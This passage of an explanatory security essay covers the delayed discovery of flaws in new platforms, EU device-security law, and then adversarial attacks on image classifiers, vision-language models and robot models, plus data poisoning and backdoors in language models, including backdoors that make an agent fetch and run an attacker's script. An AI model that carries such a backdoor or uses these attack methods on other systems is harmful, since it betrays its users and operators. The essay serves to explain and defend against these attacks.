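| Median days to first flaw, counting those | 83 | 89 | 60 |

The most surprising figure is the share of first flaws that also affected earlier versions. These flaws had been in the code through at least one previous release without anybody reporting them, so they can't have been easy to find. Attackers have had years to study old code, which programmers like to reuse because they think it has proved itself. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code.

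Clark and colleagues conclude that the wait depends mainly on how familiar attackers are with a system, and much less on how good the code is. Attackers have to learn how a system works before they can find a flaw, and that takes time even if the system is full of flaws. The first discovery makes the next one easier because it gives the finder tools and knowledge, and it may show other attackers where to look. The researchers offer these as possible causes and didn't test them. Access to the source code evidently wasn't decisive, since open-source products had the longer median wait. Anderson's first step suggests a simpler reason that probably also contributes. A platform with few users offers few victims, so attackers have little reason to target it until it starts to attract buyers.

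The figures record when someone published a flaw, which an attacker may have used quietly long before. The median ratio falls to 1.0 when flaws already public at release are counted. A steady rate of discovery would produce that ratio, which still contradicts the engineers' expectation of a ratio below 1. The medians for open-source and closed-source products are both lower than the median for all releases, which is hard to explain because those two groups contain 679 of the 700 releases. Many releases also share code, because 508 of them come from 13 open-source products. The finding that new releases don't attract a rush of discoveries looks sound, but I would not rely on the exact size of the effect.

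Microsoft's comparison of two Windows versions shows how the effect can mislead. In Vista's first year, people found 66 vulnerabilities in it and 119 in Windows XP, and Microsoft credited its new secure development process for the lower number. But XP was six years old by then, and only 28 vulnerabilities had been found in its own first year.

Anderson's student Andy Ozment studied bug reports and concluded that software does improve over longer periods. This is compatible with the earlier result if people find few bugs at first, more as they learn the system, and fewer after years of repairs.

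A first few months, or even years, without reported security problems are therefore poor evidence that a platform is secure. During this quiet period, developers and customers come to depend on the platform's design, so the maker sees little sign of trouble while changes would be easiest. Clark and colleagues studied new versions of established software, so applying their result to whole platforms is an extrapolation. If it holds, a platform built from new code should have a longer quiet period than one assembled from familiar parts. Connected cameras were closer to the second kind, since Mirai needed only a standard login service and a list of passwords to break into them.

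### Objections to the historical claim

A list of famous incidents can make new platforms look more dangerous than they are, because people rarely write about devices that attackers ignored. The honeymoon study avoids part of this problem because it covers products chosen for their popularity. However, it leaves out products that didn't appear in the vulnerability databases, so it can't show how many popular products never had a known flaw. A proper test would start from a list of new platforms drawn up before anyone knew what would happen to them. Without such a test, the cases support the claim that makers repeatedly left new inputs undefended, but they can't show how common this is.

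Some platforms, however, started out more closed than the ones before them. On an iPhone or an Android phone, each app runs in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data unless the owner gives permission. A program on a 1990s PC could read and change almost anything. The iPhone also normally refuses software without a digital signature that Apple accepts. These restrictions count against the idea that security simply gets worse with each new platform. Developers still wrote apps for the iPhone in huge numbers, which counts against Anderson's claim about them.

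Anderson would reply that makers adopt security when it also serves their business. In his 2001 paper he described printers that check for the maker's own toner and quietly drop from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch if they find a competitor's. A year later he attacked Trusted Computing, a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to put a security chip in every PC, arguing that it seemed better suited to locking customers into Windows and Office than to preventing infections. App stores likewise give the platform's owner control over what developers can sell. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the theory, which predicts less if it fits both open and closed platforms.

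Sandboxes are also limited because they confine apps, while the Stagefright flaws and the 2021 attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone involved code that handled incoming messages. A new platform can close an old route and open another. The history therefore supports the claim that new platforms give attackers new ways in, but it doesn't show that each platform is less secure than the one before it.

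The third objection concerns how attack surface is counted. In *Hardware Attack Surface Widening*, an early 2020 article in Semiconductor Engineering, the Nvidia security researcher Robert van Spyk said that "the attack surface per device is actually shrinking", particularly on Android, while that of the whole ecosystem was growing. He gave no measurements, but both can happen at once. If a household replaces one computer that has an attack surface of 10 with twenty devices that have 2 each, every device has a smaller attack surface than the old computer, but the household's total rises from 10 to 40. The per-device figure matters more to someone worried about spyware on a phone, while the total matters more to a company like Dyn, which has to worry about every badly defended device on the internet.

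### Whether the law changes the incentives

If the trouble lies in incentives, laws might fix what better engineering advice hasn't. Since January 2020, California has required connected devices to have basic security features and unique passwords. Britain's rules for consumer devices ban shared passwords and also require makers to publish a contact for people who find flaws and to state how long they will provide security updates. *The security rules every company selling connected devices must now follow* (Dunsby, 2026) lists the British rules among those that sellers had to follow in October 2026. The British rules set no minimum for the update period, so a maker can comply by announcing a short one. Disclosing the period helps buyers tell good devices from bad, which Akerlof showed was hard for buyers of used cars, but only on how long updates will last.

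The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires much more. Its opening recital lists two problems, insecure products with patchy updates and users who lack the information to choose better ones, which is close to Anderson's diagnosis. Makers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time, and tell buyers the month and year when support ends. Products must have secure default settings and, where applicable, install security updates automatically unless the user opts out. Makers must also check the components they buy from others. A company that breaks the main requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

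In the invented example, if launching late still cost the maker $10 million, it would need to expect about a two-thirds chance of the €15 million fine (about $16 million) for security work to pay off. But the Act also applies to competitors, who can't sell in the EU until they have done the same work. If that reduced the cost of launching late to zero, a 3% chance of the fine would be enough. The common deadline may therefore matter more than the size of the penalty, at least among companies that depend on European sales.

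Only part of the Act applies so far. The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its reporting website the same day (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A maker that learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first version of the website can't accept reports directly from a company's software, so staff have to fill in a form for each event.

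The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act still start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026) and Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (December 2026) both give that date. Devices sold before then are exempt from these requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties still apply. A camera bought in 2026 with a weak password can therefore stay in use for years without breaking the new design rules.

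Enforcing the Act raises a problem that Anderson described in 2001. Governments once tested the secure systems they meant to buy, but later schemes let vendors choose and pay their testers, and vendors looked for the most lenient ones. Stanislavova notes that most makers can assess their own products under the Act, while independent bodies check higher-risk ones such as firewalls. National authorities can withdraw products and impose fines afterwards, so enforcement depends heavily on how often they check.

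The reporting rule also gives a company that would rather not report a reason not to investigate, because the 24 hours start when the maker becomes aware of an attack. The Act partly counters this by requiring makers to give outsiders a contact for reporting flaws. It also requires the Commission to assess the reporting website by September 2028 and publish its first evaluation of the whole Act by December 2030.

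## Inputs altered to make a model misjudge

An attacker can use an adversarial example, a deliberately altered picture, to make the camera's person detector miss a person who is plainly there. The European Union's rules suit weaknesses that a maker can remove with an update, but researchers have known about this one for more than a decade and still can't remove it.

In most experiments, the attacker starts with a picture that the system classifies correctly and may change each pixel value by no more than a small amount, e. Digital images usually store each value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible step is 1/255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that a classifier should not treat two pictures differently when every difference between them is smaller than the image's precision.

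Attackers search for inputs that a model will misjudge, called adversarial examples, rather than waiting for errors to happen by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary pictures wrong, but 99% of altered versions that people could still read. A model's low error rate on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack.

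Unlike the malformed video files that let a sender run code through Stagefright, an adversarial picture is a valid file, and the program that processes it need not contain a bug. The attacker gains only what follows from the model's wrong answer, such as an alarm that fails to sound.

### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value x by a weight w and adds up the results:

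score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose it reports a person when the score is above zero. An attacker who wants to raise the score adds e to every pixel value that has a positive weight and subtracts e from every value that has a negative one. Each change then raises the score by e times the size of that weight, so the total is

shift = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each value changes by e = 1/255, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. With the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, that could raise the classifier's confidence that a person is present from 5% to 95%, although no pixel value changes by more than one level. To hide a person, the attacker reverses the sign of every change.

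Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has a size of 0.01, adding or subtracting 1/255 at random typically shifts the score by about 0.015, while the attack shifts it nearly 400 times as much. A detector that works well on grainy pictures can therefore still be easy to fool.

### How attackers find the changes

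A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but an attacker with a copy of it can find out which way to push each one. Training computes how the error L changes with each weight. The attacker runs the same calculation for the pixels and leaves the weights alone:

x′ = x + e · sign(∂L/∂x)

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel by a small amount, e, in the direction that raises the model's error. In a test on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping every pixel within e of its original value. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker lowers the error for that answer instead of raising the error for the right one.

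Most commercial systems keep their weights secret, so an attacker may see only the answers. The attacker can still send in slightly different versions of a picture and keep the changes that bring the system closer to a mistake. This is easy when the system returns precise probabilities, but many language models that read images return only text. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a way round this in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*. When they asked a model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100 that a picture contained a dog, its answers were mostly 0, 5 or 95, too coarse to guide a search. But the model could compare two pictures and pick the one less likely to contain a dog. The attacker therefore changes a random square of the picture, asks the model to compare the new version with the old, and keeps the change if the model picks the new one.

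The other option is transfer, in which an attacker computes the changes on a model that anyone can download and then sends the altered picture to the real target, which often makes the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 57 photographs that every model had recognised correctly. An attack succeeded if it made the model answer that the pictured object was absent.

| Model | Queries only | Transfer only | Transfer, then queries |
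|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Transfer usually worked better than querying, and combining them worked better than either. Zhang and colleagues claim that more capable models are easier to attack with queries because they make better comparisons. The results for the three Qwen models they tested fit this claim, with success rising from 5.3% on the smallest to 47.4% on the largest, but among the Claude models, the small Haiku was the easiest to fool.

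### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear classifier. Designers prefer nearly linear components because they make a network easier to train. The success of the one-step attack supports this explanation, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption and found it false. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each. Under the assumption, a picture and its altered version would lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Many small contributions might still add up across several regions, so the result counts against the strict version of the explanation more than the loose one.

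A second explanation is geometric. For an artificial dataset, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved an upper limit on the average distance from a point to the nearest error in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The limit depends on the model's error rate but not on the type of model. The proof relies on concentration of measure, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes as the tendency of most points in a high-dimensional space to lie close to any large enough set.

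For example, on a sphere of radius 388 in 150,528 dimensions, two random points are about 549 apart. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, at least half of all points lie within about 2.3 of an error, however the errors are arranged. To double that distance, its designers would have to cut the error rate to about two in a million. On this view, a classifier that makes an appreciable number of ordinary errors will also have adversarial examples.

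However, photographs don't fill a sphere evenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the geometric result as a warning and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. If the result applied to photographs, it would also apply to people, because they make errors too, yet such tiny changes rarely seem to fool them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. They define a feature f as any function that computes a number from a picture x, and give the picture a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. Ordinary training rewards a network for using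 any useful feature, including patterns that people can't see and that a tiny change can reverse.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used a standard set of small photographs. The researchers altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different category, for example taking a cat for a dog, and then relabelled it to match. To a person, nearly every label in the new set looked wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did well on normal photographs with correct labels. The slight changes must therefore have contained real information about what dogs look like in photographs. In a second experiment, the researchers built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on that set produced a fairly resistant network.

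This also explains why an input that fools one network can also fool another, because two networks trained on similar data will pick up similar fragile features. But this explanation doesn't cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use fragile features from those that exploit weaknesses specific to one network's weights.

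Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers still don't agree on why these altered inputs fool models. They suspect that networks represent more features than they have room for, which makes features overlap and lets an attacker disturb one by slightly changing many others. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a realistic network, they could test only how such training affected overlap, which they measured indirectly.

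The fragile-feature account has the most direct evidence from real photographs. It also fits a loose version of the first explanation, since an attack could work by adding up many small changes to fragile features.

### Stickers, a turtle and real cars

An attacker who alters an object instead of a file has much less control over the image the model receives. The camera's distance and angle change, the light varies, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Early researchers dealt with this by searching for patterns that worked on average over many views, and by allowing large changes to a small area. In 2017 American researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image recognition model classified it as a speed limit sign. The same year, a group at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that another model labelled a rifle from most angles.

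These demonstrations made the problem famous, but they targeted research models. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, warn that attacks from the academic literature may fail in real conditions, and that an intruder who already has access to the computer often has easier ways to get the same result. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system on the road, but the result may not hold for other cars.

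Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a broader test on four recent car models from leading brands. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers or posters to stop a system recognising a sign, and computed each attack on two publicly available AI models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and AI model. The researchers drove towards each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

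The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks transferred between research models.

Wang and colleagues think part of the reason is that cars remember signs. They showed each car an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as though the sign were there. Against such a car, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it succeeds 35% of the time. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work just once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it a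 65% chance overall. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for this memory, some reported success rates fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

But memory can't explain the differences between the four cars. The only car the attacks fooled had this memory, and the only car without it resisted every attack. A likelier reason for most of the failures is that the carmakers' models differ from those the researchers used to compute the attacks. The slow speed may also have helped the cars by giving them more time to recognize each sign.

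### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence is to attack the model during training. At each step the training program looks for the change δ, within the limit e, that does most harm to the current model, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures. Ordinary training minimises the average error, while adversarial training minimises the average of the worst error within reach:

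minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), where no value in δ exceeds e

In the first experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training a network on adversarially altered digits cut its error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with added random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. When the adversarially trained network failed, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

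In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give figures for four strong modern classifiers that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attack methods. Here it could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Adversarially trained model | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under AutoAttack |
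|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The best of the four models still gets more than a third of the pictures wrong under attack. Training is also slower, because these models used a three-step attack for each adjustment of the weights, which roughly quadruples the computation.

Models trained to resist altered pictures tend to be less accurate on ordinary ones. Papers on these robust models seldom report how well the same network would have done with normal training, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made the comparison for 186 models. The 30 models for the 1,000-category task averaged 73.1% on ordinary pictures, 8.5 percentage points below the same designs with normal training. The true gap is probably larger, because Bunzel took many of the normal figures from the original training recipes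 and not from later, better ones. On an easier task with ten categories, the most robust model got 93.6% of ordinary pictures right and 75.3% under attack, with changes of up to 8/255. The best normal model got 99.5% of ordinary pictures right. The robust model therefore makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures, which makes it a poor choice if attacks are rare.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. Training against small changes to each pixel, for example, doesn't protect against stickers, which change a few pixels a great deal. To look for other gaps, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust models confidently labelled differently, for instance as "lion" and "golden retriever". They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models used to make the pictures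 matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because one model in each disagreeing pair always matches the person's choice. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Resistance to small changes evidently doesn't make a model classify pictures as people do.

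An alternative is to detect and reject altered inputs, but the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes reliable detection as an open research problem and the best available measures as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. CSET expects more protection from the system around the model, such as redundant components and people who can step in. The cars' memory for signs is a modest example of such protection, even if its designers added it for other reasons.

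### Models that read images

Language models that accept pictures have the same weakness (and a picture can also contain written instructions, which is a form of prompt injection). In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make three commercial models describe a different picture from the one they were given. They took 100 random pairs of pictures and altered the first of each pair until eight freely available image-processing networks represented it much like the second. They decided where to concentrate the changes by covering parts of the picture and recording how another model's description changed.

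With changes of up to 16/255 and no queries to the target, the attack succeeded on 93% of pairs against GPT-5, 81% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second version, which sent the target 121 queries per picture to find its sensitive areas, did slightly better. Its success depended heavily on how much it could change:

| Largest change to a pixel value | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
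|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

An attack counted as successful if an automatic comparison gave the two descriptions a similarity of at least 0.3 out of 1, which is a loose threshold. In the version without queries, GPT-5's description matched all three keywords for the intended picture in only 19% of cases, and Claude's did in 10%. The attack often moved the description towards the intended picture without fully matching it.

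The best earlier attack in the comparison succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 20% of the time, while this method succeeded 64% of the time. A low success rate may therefore mean only that nobody has yet tried the right method. When Claude reasoned at length before answering, 60% of attacks still succeeded.

Other comparisons show that some models are easier to fool than others. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested an attack that alters both a picture and its caption before a model is asked whether the two match. The attack succeeded about 69% of the time against the small GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% of the time against two small GPT-5 models. Among small open models, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that attacks meant to produce a chosen answer worked about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and over 45% of the time on Granite-Vision. Given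 the experience with Claude, the 2% figure needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks.

### Models that steer robots

Some newer models take a camera picture and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm, so a model's mistake can make the arm move wrongly. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed patches that look like ordinary pictures and that an attacker could print and leave in the robot's view. In simulation, a robot running the OpenVLA model failed 86.0% of its tasks with such a patch in view, even though the researchers had used only the model's outputs to design it. The robot failed 39.5% with a harmless patch and 23.5% with none, so the attack caused only part of those failures. With a second model, π₀-FAST, the failure rate rose from 20.8% with a harmless patch to 100% with an attack patch.

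Han and colleagues also report a "physical" failure rate of 79.3% for OpenVLA. They designed the patches for this test with a version of the model trained on real-world data, but measured the failures in simulation. They tested the attack on a real arm in one task, putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, resumed when they took it away and stopped again when they put it back. This shows that the attack can work on real hardware, but not how often it does.

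The attack also needs a lot of access to the model. By default, designing one patch takes 204,800 queries (100 rounds of 2,048), which is realistic for someone with a copy of the model but hardly for a visitor to a factory. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) relaxed a different assumption, that the attacker can observe the robot's whole task in advance. Their attacker designs a fixed patch using only a short stretch from the start of the task, and the patch still significantly reduced robots' success in simulation and in real environments. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) presented a defence that reduced the damage from their own patches, but they measured this in simulation.

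## Attacks through training data and on what a model stores

An attacker who alters a picture targets a model that is already trained. Attackers can also act earlier, through data poisoning, by planting material in a training set drawn from the public web. They can also recover some of the training data, because the model's weights keep traces of it, some of which appear in its answers.

The crudest kind of poisoning makes the system worse at everything, which its developer will soon notice. A more careful attacker targets a single input, such as one person's photograph, or plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

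### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose a burglar wants the camera's person detector to ignore anyone who wears a yellow star.

1. The burglar chooses the star as the trigger because it almost never appears in ordinary pictures of porches.
2. The burglar publishes pictures of people wearing the star, with captions that describe an empty porch. The maker's software collects them and takes the labels from the captions.
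3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on these pictures. The star is the best clue to their labels, so the detector comes to treat it as a sign that nobody is there.
4. The maker tests the detector on ordinary pictures. None contains a star, so the results look normal.
5. The burglar puts on a star and walks up to the door.

A linear classifier shows why a few planted pictures can be enough. Let t be 1 if a picture contains the star and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be the weight on t. With the usual measure of error, the rate at which the error changes with this weight is

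∂L/∂w = (p − y) × t

where p is the probability the classifier gives to "person" and y is the label (1 for a person, 0 for none). Every clean picture has t = 0 and leaves w exactly where it was, whether there are ten thousand such pictures or ten million. Only the poisoned pictures move it. If training takes one picture at a time with a step size of 0.1 and the other weights stay fixed, about 40 poisoned pictures reduce the classifier's confidence in a person wearing the star from 95% to 50%. Neural networks are less tidy, because one weight serves many features and clean training can disturb what the poison taught.

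### Getting poison into a training set

Most early research assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an attacker could do this. Large picture datasets of the time were lists of web addresses with captions, so each user had to download the pictures again. Some addresses belonged to domains whose owners had stopped paying for them. Anyone could buy such a domain and put different pictures at the old addresses.

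At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of the about 408 million pictures it lists. The buyer couldn't change the captions, but this didn't matter much. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, and in a second test it got a chosen picture flagged as indecent more than 90% of the time.

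They also bought some of the domains and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then looked for anyone who had already used the attack. In one dataset they found a single domain that fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only serving advertisements.

A second attack used Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets came from snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, taken one article at a time in a predictable order. Someone who edited an article just before it was copied would get the edit into the snapshot, where it would stay even after editors undid it on the site.

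The proposed defence against bought domains is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short number that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted it. Attackers had long bought expired domains to serve malware to sites that still loaded code from them, and a hash protects against that too. Hashes are harder to use for pictures than for code because websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures. About 175 million of the pictures in LAION-400M had changed since its makers compiled the list. A strict check would reject them all, although Carlini and colleagues found nothing malicious in the sample of domains they examined.

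*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can plant text in training data through comment sections and other public discussion pages, without owning a website. It also gives a method for estimating how much planted text survives crawling and filtering before training, steps that earlier work had ignored.

### The 250-document study

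Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, this would mean about 155,000 documents of the length used in the next experiment, which made large models look fairly safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount of poison needed grows with the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

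They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave each model about 20 tokens of text per weight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in all, including repeated runs and some models given half or double the data.

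They measured gibberish by perplexity, which shows how unpredictable the tokens in a text are:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 50 means the text was as hard to predict as if each token had been picked at random from 50 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

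The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. This is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. The attack still worked even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. "Near-constant" slightly overstates the result for the runs with 250 documents, because the backdoor appeared latest and weakest in the smallest model. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

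The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two other tests. One taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German. The other poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples in that test from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

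A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is little more than a nuisance. Souly and colleagues didn't test more harmful behaviour, models with more than 13 billion weights, or whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also pointed out that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could simply make the page longer.

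### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more harmful backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change this script at any time without touching the model again. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

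They compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, and the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request from someone whose computer has such a folder. With this second trigger, the attacker has nothing more to do once the training data is in place.

| Model size (weights) | Success with file path | Success with rare characters |
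|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates can be much higher than the success rate on a single try, because Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. If the rate over 32 tries is 92.7%, the rate on a single try could be as low as about 8%. But an attacker whose trigger comes up every day in many offices gets many tries.

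The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Those that imitated a conversation with an agent had a success rate of only 3.2% on the largest model with the file path. The successful ones stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Such documents are also harder to filter because they don't look like an attack. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), and without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs.

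The main experiments used about 500,000 poisoned documents, so this result doesn't mean that 250 documents can take over a computer. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the success rate with the rare characters as the trigger fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, in a single run at each level. They didn't test the file path, which is the more worrying trigger, with so few documents.

Clean training doesn't always leave a backdoor intact. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests was enough to make it comply with more than 90% of such requests when the trigger was present. A later round of clean training on people's preferences between answers switched this backdoor off. The same kind of training hardly affected the one planted by Hu and colleagues. A likely reason is that the preference data was about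 refusing harmful requests, so it worked directly against the first backdoor and had nothing to do with the second. If so, clean training is a poor defence against a backdoor whose purpose the developer hasn't guessed. (Attackers can also plant entries in an agent's memory, which needs no training at all.)

### Backdoors that no test can find

A company hired to train a model has much more power over it than someone who can only publish web pages. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved how far this power goes in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, without the bank finding out.

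Their first method uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and nobody can forge one without the secret key. The firm builds this check into the classifier, which treats some minor digits of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants, and otherwise it works normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the classifier misbehaves.

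This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography already assumes that they exist. Testing does not reveal the attack, but a bank that examined the inside of the classifier might recognise the signature check.

The second method also defeats examination, but only for certain ways of training. One of them computes

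answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the application and each gᵢ is a list of random numbers. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest firm follows the procedure exactly, except that it draws the lists gᵢ from a rigged source. It knows a secret list k for which every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an application therefore shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

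Even with all the weights and training data, the bank may be unable to tell whether the numbers were rigged. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for codes meant to resist quantum computers.

Both methods need a dishonest trainer, and the second proof covers only simple networks that are very different from language models. With the second method, anyone who obtains one application before and after the change can also recover the secret by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the firm used them. Adding noise to every input can also neutralise a backdoor, but only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers it.

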